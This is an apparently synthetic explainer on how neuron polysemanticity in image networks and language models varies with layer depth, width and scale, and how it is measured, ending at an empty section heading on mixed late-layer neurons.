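# How neuron polysemanticity varies with layer depth, network width and model scale

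## What is a polysemantic neuron, and why might depth, width or scale matter?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in a neural network that responds to several unrelated things. The usual example comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier used in much early interpretability research. Its neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. No hidden property shared by cats and cars seems to explain this. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that images optimized to activate the neuron contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

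A monosemantic neuron responds to only one thing. The difference matters to anyone trying to work out what a network computes by examining its parts. If one neuron detects wheels and another detects cars, a positive weight from the first to the second has an obvious meaning. If each neuron responds to five things, the same weight stands for 25 possible connections, as Olah and colleagues point out, and nobody can consider them individually.

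It would be useful to know where in a network polysemantic neurons sit, and whether wider or larger networks have fewer of them. Neither question is simple, because several things inside a network change at once with layer depth, width or size.

### Neurons in image networks and in transformers

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

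A convolutional network, the classic design for images, computes each activation from a small patch of the previous layer, using the same weights across the whole image. This produces a map of activations called a channel. Researchers count each channel as one neuron because a single set of weights produces it, which gives InceptionV1 about 10,000 neurons. A neuron's weights can be surprisingly easy to interpret. Olah and colleagues found that in the 5-by-5 grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a more sophisticated one, the strong positive weights were arranged along a curve.

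A transformer, the design behind today's language models, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. The layers come in blocks: an attention layer moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. If $h$ is the token's residual stream vector, the MLP layer computes

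$$m = \phi(W_{\text{in}}\,h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\,m + b_{\text{out}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ belongs to one neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of its row with $h$, adds its bias and applies the nonlinearity $\phi$, often GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Most models also normalize $h$ before the dot product. The vector $m$ holds the resulting activations, with one coordinate per neuron. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction that one neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires. The width of the layer is the number of neurons, typically four times the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

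### Why a single neuron might mean anything

There is no obvious reason why one coordinate of a long vector, such as the residual stream, should correspond to a sensible concept. If you rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically but have entirely different coordinates.

Rotating the inputs to an MLP layer's neurons, applying the nonlinearity and then rotating back generally changes the result, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), a ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Interpretability researchers call a set of coordinates singled out in this way a privileged basis, and many of them use the word "neuron" only for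 coordinates in such a basis.

A privileged basis makes it plausible that concepts line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* starts from the finding that some coordinates of the residual stream are special in practice, although the theory predicts that none should be. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the optimizer used in training, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

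### Features, and neurons that mix them

The things a neuron responds to are called features, but no definition of the term satisfies everyone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat" does. It could be a property that humans understand, but that excludes anything a network has discovered and we haven't. They prefer to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular. This definition is also awkward for comparing small and large networks, because it assumes that size eventually produces neurons that each respond to one feature. A looser definition, which avoids that assumption, is that a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such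 as "this text is French".

Some neurons in language models seem to detect a single feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes, and found neurons for French text and for code in the programming language Go. They hesitate to call these neurons monosemantic because the French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French, and ruling out a second, very rare trigger would mean searching billions of tokens.

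The same study gives an example of the opposite, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. It responds to "factors" in "prime factors", to "International Coven" (the beginning of "International Covenant") and to many other unrelated word sequences. Someone who looked only at its strongest activations could easily mistake it for a detector of a piece of German spelling, because 16 of the top 20 across 10 billion tokens fell on one fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe".

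*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron in GPT2-Medium that fires on commas in lists, on adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and on some prepositions. Neuroscientists call a related property of brain cells mixed selectivity.

### Superposition, and why it forces mixing

The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In a space of $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can give each feature one of these almost perpendicular directions, but the features then interfere, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse (rarely active), because interfering features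 are then rarely active together, and a nonlinearity with a threshold can filter out small errors.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks, for instance by training one to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

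If a layer has more features than neurons, and every feature excites at least one neuron, then some neurons must respond to more than one feature, by the pigeonhole principle. With $m$ features and $n$ neurons, there are at least $m$ pairings of a feature with a neuron, so the average neuron responds to at least $m/n$ features. For 5,000 features and 1,000 neurons, that is an average of at least five features per neuron.

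In practice, features tend to spread over several neurons, which raises the average. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in a single layer that respond to the phrase "social security". Each also fires on many other things, so none reliably detects the phrase on its own. But those other things differ from neuron to neuron, and the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

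The counting argument fixes the average number of features per neuron but barely constrains how those features are distributed. In the layer with 1,000 neurons and 5,000 features, 900 neurons could be monosemantic if the other 100 carried 41 features each. Alternatively, every neuron could respond to five features. So even if we knew exactly how many features a layer represents, we couldn't deduce what fraction of its neurons are monosemantic.

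### Polysemanticity without superposition

Superposition (in the strong form above) implies polysemantic neurons, but finding such neurons doesn't prove superposition. People often treat the two as one phenomenon. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes several ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

The simplest is that a layer has room for every feature but the features don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a small network has to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. A natural method uses the identity

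$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

and assigns some neurons to $x+y$ and others to $x-y$. A researcher who varies one input at a time will find a neuron that fires when $x$ is large and also when $y$ is large, and will write it down as polysemantic. Yet the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. One could reply that $x+y$ was the real feature all along and the researcher was looking for the wrong thing. A comment under the post pushes this further: to someone who had never studied thermodynamics, a neuron that tracked entropy would seem to respond to heat and, for no apparent reason, to the mixing of gases.

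Features also might not be directions. Black and colleagues scaled up the activations that a photograph of a cougar produces in InceptionV1, without changing their direction, and the network classified the animal as a cheetah. If a vector's length can change its meaning, we can't count features by counting directions.

Neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has more neurons than features, as a toy experiment shows. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 sparse features into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 neurons, two per feature, to recover them. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same error. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron, but at low rates many neurons fired for a large fraction of all the features. A shortage of neurons therefore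 can't explain the polysemanticity, although the features did arrive in superposition, since 512 of them shared 64 inputs.

How much of this happens in real models is unclear. The Alignment Forum post reports no concrete demonstration from one, and its guess is that superposition causes a substantial part of observed polysemanticity, which seems fair. But a rise in polysemanticity from one layer or model to another could still reflect either more features per neuron or a change in how training happened to line features up, and we can't tell which from the neurons alone.

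### What depth, width and scale could change

Depth is a layer's position between input and output, which researchers express as a fraction when they compare networks with different numbers of layers. It could matter because layers at different depths represent different kinds and numbers of features. In image networks, early layers detect edges and curves, and later ones detect object parts such as floppy ears and wheels. There are many more kinds of object part than edge orientations, so features might be more crowded towards the output.

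In language models, the same reasoning suggests the opposite pattern, with more polysemanticity in early layers. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that features in early layers often turn raw tokens into meaningful units, for example by joining the pieces of a word, while middle layers hold more abstract features and late layers convert abstractions back into tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, and even if only a tiny fraction are worth detecting, they will outnumber the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues note that these features also interfere little when superposed, because only one two-token sequence can end at any given token, so no two are active at once. A feature such as "this text is French" is active across a whole passage, alongside many other features, and interference with it would do damage at every token,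 which makes it a better candidate for a neuron of its own.

Widening a layer increases the number of neurons, $n$, in the counting argument's ratio $m/n$, so each neuron should represent fewer features on average if the number of features, $m$, stays fixed. But $m$ may also grow, because a network may use extra neurons to represent rarer features it had previously ignored, as well as to separate features it had mixed. If $m$ grows as fast as $n$, the average number of features per neuron doesn't fall. The width of the residual stream is a separate quantity, though designers usually increase it along with the number of neurons per layer.

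Scale is the number of parameters in the whole model, and changing it changes width and depth together. In the study by Gurnee and colleagues, the Pythia models range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from about 12,000 to about 524,000 neurons, so the largest has roughly a hundred times the parameters of the smallest but only about forty times the neurons. The set of features also changes with scale. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, where a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online text. Training often differs too, since developers tend to train larger models on more data. Pythia is useful partly because every model in the family was trained on the same mixture of data and the same number of tokens, although the larger ones still required more computation.

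### The number of clean neurons and their share

"Do larger models have more monosemantic neurons?" can refer to the number of such neurons or to their share of all neurons. If a model with 10,000 neurons has 1,000 monosemantic ones and a model with 100,000 neurons has 4,000, the number has quadrupled but the share has fallen from 10% to 4%.

Those invented figures resemble a real trend in a related group of neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted Rosetta neurons, which are neurons whose activation pattern recurs in an independently trained model. In language models of up to 30 billion parameters, the count grew roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the total number of neurons and $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Their share of all neurons therefore changes roughly as $N^{\alpha-1}$, which falls as $N$ grows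 because $\alpha$ is below 1. With $\alpha = 0.6$, ten times as many neurons would give about four times as many Rosetta neurons, at about 40% of their former share. Rosetta neurons are not necessarily monosemantic, but the share of any group of neurons that grows more slowly than the network also falls.

The number of monosemantic neurons matters to someone who needs a detector for one particular feature, while their share matters to someone who wants to explain the whole network neuron by neuron. A researcher who picks neurons at random and judges each one is estimating the share. A researcher who picks a feature and searches for the neuron that detects it best can get better results from a bigger model simply because there are more neurons to search. The two researchers can therefore report opposite trends for the same pair of models and both be right.

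## How is a neuron's polysemanticity measured, and can layers and models be compared?

Researchers cannot yet list every feature a neuron responds to, so they use indirect measures, such as whether a person can name what the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly have in common. These measures work reasonably well for comparing two models of the same size on the same data. They are less reliable for comparing layers, or small models with large ones, because the errors in most of these measures change with depth or size.

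### Looking at the strongest activations

The most direct method is to run a lot of text or images through a network and look at the inputs on which a neuron fires most strongly. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues did this for 60 neurons from each model they tested. For each neuron, an evaluator, one of the authors, spent one or two minutes on about 20 text snippets with the activations highlighted, without knowing which model the neuron came from. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

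These judgements can be wrong in either direction. Evaluators may miss a subtle rule in two minutes. They may also accept a rule that is too broad, because the snippets rarely include text that fits the rule but doesn't activate the neuron. For example, a neuron that fires on only some phrases about music could be mistaken for one that fires on music in general. Evaluators also apply different standards. One marked about 20% of the neurons in ordinary models as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40%, apparently because the first was less willing to ignore weak activations. With 60 neurons per model, sampling error alone is about 12 percentage points either way.

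A more serious problem is that the strongest activations can be unrepresentative of the rest. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on a rare phrase that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, and at strength 6 on three unrelated words that each occur once in 1,000 tokens. In 10 million tokens, the phrase appears 100 times and the three words appear 30,000 times in total. The top 20 examples all contain the phrase, so the neuron seems to respond only to that phrase, even though it accounts for just 0.3% of the neuron's firings. A real example is neuron 111 in the smallest Pythia model, which looked like a detector for a fragment of German.

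Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to their paper. They had hoped that a neuron that is monosemantic when it fires strongly would usually be monosemantic in general. Further experiments made them less optimistic, at least when researchers optimize for clean strong activations, and they now think the metric is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models. Their later work, *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined the full range of activations instead.

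The method is probably also biased against large models. If neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, as Elhage and colleagues suspect, people will recognize fewer of them in two minutes, and the share of neurons rated interpretable will fall even if polysemanticity doesn't change.

There may be a similar bias against late layers. One last-layer neuron in their study fires on the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model write "stragglers". This function is simple to describe from the neuron's output, but someone who sees only the text that activates the neuron has to notice what comes next.

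Psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, offers a more objective test. Typically, a person sees some images that activate a unit strongly and some that activate it weakly, then predicts which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a unit's score is how far people's accuracy exceeds 50%. The test doesn't rely on an evaluator's own standard for what counts as a single rule, but it measures predictability, which isn't quite the same as monosemanticity. Someone who has seen that a unit responds to both cats and cars can correctly pick out a new picture of a cat, even though the unit is polysemantic.

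Such experiments are also slow. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* introduces an automated measure that correlates well with the human results, and applies it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. This avoids the slow experiments, but the measure was validated against people's predictions, so the ambiguity about what those predictions mean also applies to it.

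### Matching a unit to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human evaluator with a set of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. Their method treats each unit of a convolutional network as an attempt to outline a concept:

1. Record the unit's activation map for every image, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed.
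2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and highlight the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, compare the highlighted pixels $M$ with the labelled pixels $L$, adding up over the images:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match. A unit counts as a detector if its ratio exceeds 0.04 for some concept. If several concepts pass, the unit is labeled only with the one that has the highest ratio. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect.

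The threshold is lenient. If the highlighted and labelled areas are equally large, an overlap of less than 8% of either area can pass, so more than 92% of what the unit highlights can be something else. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold leaves the ranking of networks stable. This supports comparisons between networks, but a unit counted as a "detector" can still be polysemantic. For example, a unit that detects both cats and cars would be counted as a detector of only one of them.

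The method does detect a real property of individual units. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of a layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the method detected 80% fewer concepts, although the rotated layer contained the same information.

Layers are hard to compare because the automatic labels suit late layers better. The researchers asked raters whether these labels described AlexNet units that people could interpret. Raters accepted 37% of the labels in the first convolutional layer and 71% in the fifth. They accepted 82% of human-written labels in the first layer, so most of the shortfall there came from the automatic method, whose vocabulary had few suitable words for low-level patterns. Human-written labels also did best in the fifth layer, at 91%, which suggests that people agree more easily about objects than about textures. Any test that relies on human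 judgement could therefore favour late layers.

Differences in width also make layers hard to compare. The layer's score is a count, and a wider layer has more chances to match another concept, so a higher score doesn't imply that a larger share of its units are clean.

### The class selectivity index

Another measure needs only the class labels that come with an image dataset. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, borrowed it from neuroscience. For each unit, they calculated the average activation for every class (averaging first over the whole map if the unit was a convolutional channel) and then

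$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the average for the unit's favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all the other classes. With ReLU activations, the index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one.

The selectivity index can miss polysemanticity. In a network with 1,000 classes, a unit could have an average activation of 8 for cats, 8 for cars and 0 for every other class. Then $\mu_{\max} = 8$, but $\mu_{-\max} = 8/999 \approx 0.008$, because the second class's activation is averaged with 998 zeros. The selectivity is 7.992/8.008, or about 0.998, which is almost the maximum even though the unit is clearly polysemantic.

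More generally, a unit that responds equally to $k$ of $C$ classes, and to nothing else, scores

$$\frac{C-k}{C+k-2}$$

The index can rank a polysemantic unit above a monosemantic one. With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds to ten unrelated classes scores 0.98, while a unit that detects only fur and fires equally for 200 kinds of animal scores 0.67.

Scores from different datasets also aren't comparable, because the formula depends on the number of classes. A unit that responds to two classes scores 0.998 if there are 1,000 classes but 0.8 if there are ten. Early layers detect edges and colours, which occur in every class, so their units will score low even if each detects only one feature. A rise in selectivity towards the output therefore mainly shows that features are becoming more specific to classes.

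Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit carrying a little information about every class would have a low index. They therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class and so counts information about many classes. The two measures moved in opposite directions when the researchers added batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. Neither measures polysemanticity, because neither distinguishes a group of related classes from a group of unrelated ones.

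### Explanation scores

Another language model can write labels for a language model's neurons, which have no equivalent of labelled pixels. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) did this for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. GPT-4 reads the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activate a neuron most strongly, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, uses only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some test passages. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

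An explanation's score depends heavily on the test passages. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a score on a mixture of random passages and passages with the strongest activations. Scores on this mixture are higher, but they bring back the illusion from top examples, because an explanation can score well by describing only what makes the neuron fire most strongly.

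*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases generated to fit its explanation, and the explanation covered only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on one mention of "Thursday" but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, the explanation score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy in the audit, so it did not help to tell good explanations from bad ones.

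The audit was strict, since it counted any activation above zero as firing. But a wrong explanation can get a high score. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that predicts "2000" and "2001". The score came from ten passages, five with top activations and five random ones. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages will include it and reveal the mistake is about 0.05%. The research group EleutherAI makes a related criticism, that the score favours explanations that are too broad. If a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" covers every case where the feature is active, and a small test will rarely include uses of "stop" where it is inactive.

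A correct explanation with a high score doesn't establish that a neuron is monosemantic, because an explanation can list several things. One such explanation in the audit reads "verbs related to movement or running out of something". A low score doesn't establish that a neuron is polysemantic either. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, notes that a neuron might represent many concepts, or a single concept that humans have no words for.

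This ambiguity makes it hard to compare layers at different depths and models of different sizes. OpenAI says its technique works poorly for larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain", but neurons that are harder to explain aren't necessarily more polysemantic. The score also depends on the model that writes the explanations. OpenAI found that more capable explainers get higher average scores, so one model's scores from a newer explainer can't be compared with another model's 2023 scores from GPT-4.

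### Sparse probing

Sparse probing measures how many neurons are needed to detect a given feature, whereas the measures so far examine what a given neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict a feature from the activations of one layer, using text in which they knew where the feature occurred. One such feature is whether a passage is in French. A $k$-sparse probe can use at most $k$ neurons. If a probe on the best single neuron predicts the feature as well as a probe on the best 50, the feature may have a dedicated neuron.

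Choosing the best $k$ neurons is hard because the number of possible combinations is enormous. The researchers first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between text with the feature and text without it. For small $k$, they used an algorithm that provably finds the best combination among those. For larger $k$, they trained a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, retrained it, and repeated this. They scored probes by F1, which combines precision (the proportion of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the proportion of real cases that the probe finds):

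$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A neuron can have a high F1 for one feature and still be polysemantic. Suppose a neuron fires on a phrase that occurs once in 10,000 tokens and on ten unrelated phrases that are each equally rare. If the test contains 1,000 examples of the first phrase and 1,000 random tokens, only about one of the random tokens will activate the neuron, so its precision in the test is 99.9%. In ordinary text its precision is 9%, because it fires on the other phrases ten times as often as on the first.

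The remedy is to include negative examples that resemble the feature, but they must be chosen well. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe for politicians can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general if every example in the dataset is a person's name. If the negative examples are random tokens, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people in general.

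A low F1 is also ambiguous, because a feature that needs several neurons might be in superposition or might be a union of finer features that each have a clean neuron. For example, "athlete" could be covered by one neuron for footballers, one for tennis players and so on. Large models are more likely to split features this way, which makes their neurons look worse on a fixed list of coarse labels. But they also benefit from having more neurons to search, so the net effect could go in either direction and may differ between features.

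### The Polysemanticity Index

None of these methods directly tests whether a neuron responds to *several* distinct things. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose one that does, for image networks. They take the 50 image patches that activate a channel most strongly and convert each into a vector with CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space. An algorithm divides the vectors into between two and five clusters. The index then combines three quantities:

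- $S$, how tight and well separated the clusters are
- $Q$, how closely the clusters correspond to the class labels of the images
- $D$, how clearly each cluster matches one text description better than the next-best one

Gupta and Kumar compare each of the three quantities with its values on scrambled data and convert it to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. They multiply the three numbers to get the index, so a channel at chance level on all three scores 0.125.

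The calibration is a good idea but, as described, has a flaw. To scramble the data for $S$, the paper rotates all 50 vectors together. This leaves every distance between them unchanged, so the clusters stay equally well separated and every channel should come out at about 0.5. The paper instead reports that $S$ distinguishes real channels from scrambled ones perfectly, so the calculation must have differed from the description. The paper also gives two values for how well the whole index separates real from scrambled channels in the last stage of the network, 0.599 in the text and 0.987 in the accompanying table.

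The index is also unstable. The channel ranking from 40 patches has a correlation of only 0.42 with the ranking from 50, and $D$ values from a different text encoder have a correlation of about 0.21 with the originals. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that the index can't detect features that activate a channel moderately, because it relies on the top 50 patches.

The researchers validated the clusters by pasting patches into images at the point where a channel was most active. Patches from the same cluster raised the activation, but patches from the channel's other cluster lowered it, which is odd if the channel responds to both.

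Layers at different depths are also hard to compare because late channels respond to objects and their parts, which correspond to class labels and have obvious names. $Q$ and $D$ should therefore tend to rise with depth even if early channels mix as many textures as late channels mix objects and parts.

### Words with two meanings

In language models, some apparent polysemanticity comes from the words themselves. If a neuron fires on "bank" in a sentence about loans and again in a sentence about rivers, is it mixing two concepts, or detecting one word? Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how much of the overlap between activations comes from shared words. They chose 407 words with at least two clearly different meanings and compared pairs of sentences of four kinds:

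| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

For each pair, the researchers measured how similar the MLP activations were at the word in question. Across nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for synonyms. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. They tested individual neurons only in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

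Ait Hou and Hwa then applied standard polysemanticity scores to their sentences. Among the pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word form. This is a share of input pairs, not of neurons, and it covers only words with several meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa say it does not measure how much the scores overstate polysemanticity overall. When they corrected the scores in GPT-2 to account for neurons that detect word forms, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons were no longer flagged. They consider this a lower bound, because the correction covers only the 50 strongest form detectors for each word.

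Published scores are therefore probably too high wherever the method counts two senses of a word as two features, though the size of the error in ordinary text is unknown. Other results don't have this problem. For example, the evaluators in *Softmax Linear Units* accepted a single word as an explanation of a neuron, so they would have counted a neuron that fires on both senses of "bank" as interpretable.

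The correction matters most for comparisons across depth. Ait Hou and Hwa calculated a ratio that is 0 when a shared word and a shared meaning produce equal similarity, and larger when the word has more effect. It falls from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last, and from 0.91 to 0.26 in LLaMA-2-13B. Uncorrected scores will therefore tend to exaggerate polysemanticity in early layers relative to late ones. But shared words can't explain neurons like the one in Pythia that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", which have no word in common.

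## In convolutional image networks, are early or late layers more polysemantic?

Late layers probably contain a larger share of polysemantic neurons than early ones, but the evidence is thin. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) states that the share increases with depth in InceptionV1. Other studies found that neurons in later layers respond more selectively to particular classes of image, and that more of them detect recognizable objects. These findings seem to point the opposite way, because a neuron that detects dogs sounds less polysemantic than one that fires on edges in every picture.

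Most of this conflict comes from confusing how specific a feature is with how many features a neuron responds to. Some of it is real, though, and existing measurements can't fully resolve it.

### Object detectors and class selectivity increase with depth

The longer version of the Network Dissection study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), gives the most detailed counts by layer. They are for a version of AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, such as kitchens and coasts. Three people each wrote a short phrase for every unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the one whose writer was most confident if the three disagreed, and asked raters whether it was valid. The table shows how many units in each convolutional layer had a valid description and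 what kind of thing the description named.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a valid description | 57 (59%) | 126 (49%) | 247 (64%) | 258 (67%) | 194 (76%) |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
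| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

In conv1, 55 of the 57 valid descriptions were of a colour or a texture. In conv5, only 35 of 194 were, while 114 were of an object. Conv4 has slightly more object units than conv5, but because conv4 is wider, they make up 33% of its units, compared with 45% in conv5.

Zhou and colleagues also applied their automatic labelling method to VGG-16, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). In all three, higher layers had more object and scene detectors. They conclude that depth encourages concepts of greater "semantic complexity". This conclusion is about what units detect, not whether each unit detects only one thing.

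They also compared the last convolutional layers of different networks. Deeper architectures tended to have more distinct detectors in that layer, with ResNet having the most and AlexNet the fewest. But VGG had the most distinct detectors per unit, so part of ResNet's lead reflects the size of its last layer.

Morcos and colleagues found that class selectivity was also higher in later layers, both in an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

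The classification task may explain much of this. The output layer has one unit per class, so it has to be class-selective, and the layers just before it have to supply the information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, excluded the output layer from their analysis for this reason. They trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, then searched each layer for the rotation of its activations that would recover the most selectivity. As they strengthened the penalty, the average amount they could recover fell, but in the last two convolutional layers it stayed about the same. They suggest this may be because those layers are close to the output.

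Leavitt and Morcos found a mean selectivity of 0.35 in an 18-layer ResNet trained without the penalty on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes. They averaged within each layer before averaging across layers, because deeper layers have more units and would otherwise have dominated the result.

*Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), another class-based study, fits this pattern. It recorded which classes activated each neuron in VGG-16, and reports that neurons in lower layers are more likely to respond to dissimilar classes. These neurons could be more polysemantic, or they could each detect a single feature that dissimilar classes share. For example, a detector for horizontal edges will respond to zebras, bookshelves and staircases.

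### Clean early neurons and mixed late ones

The case for the opposite trend comes mostly from close study of individual neurons. Studying circuits in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found families of early neurons in which each neuron detects curves at a particular orientation. Elhage and colleagues write that many neurons in the network's early layers clearly correspond to features, and give these curve detectors as their example.

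The well-known polysemantic neurons are in later layers. Neuron 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, is in the seventh of InceptionV1's nine main blocks. Black and colleagues show another in the eighth, neuron 233 of layer inception5a, which responds to dog noses, metal poles and perhaps boats. They used a slightly different version of InceptionV1 that includes batch normalization, which the original doesn't have.

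Examples can't establish a trend, since researchers choose which neurons to show. The general claim about InceptionV1 is only a little stronger. Elhage and colleagues list it among the empirical observations that their toy models should be able to explain, but they give no percentages and don't say how anyone judged the neurons. They know this network well, so their impression deserves some weight, but nobody can check it against a count.

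Studies of other networks confirm that late layers contain polysemantic neurons, without showing that early layers contain fewer:

- *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) looked at a layer of 2,048 channels near the end of InceptionV3, a successor to InceptionV1. Most of the neurons it analysed showed some polysemanticity.
- *PURE* (2024) used CLIP to compare the images that most activate each neuron in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer. It split each neuron's images into two groups. For most neurons, this made the images within a group somewhat more alike. For a few hundred of the 2,048, it made a larger difference, which suggests that those neurons are more polysemantic. Others looked clean, including one for human arms and one for crowds.
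- In AlexNet, the mixing may get worse after the last convolutional layer. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) contrasts the dog-face detectors that Bau and colleagues reported in conv5 with the next layer, fc6, whose units often capture a mixture of concepts, according to earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues.

One study found that most neurons in a late layer were polysemantic, while another found a few hundred of 2,048 in a late layer of a different network. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first study counted neurons with any amount of polysemanticity and the second counted only those that stood out from the rest.

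### Specific neurons can still be mixed

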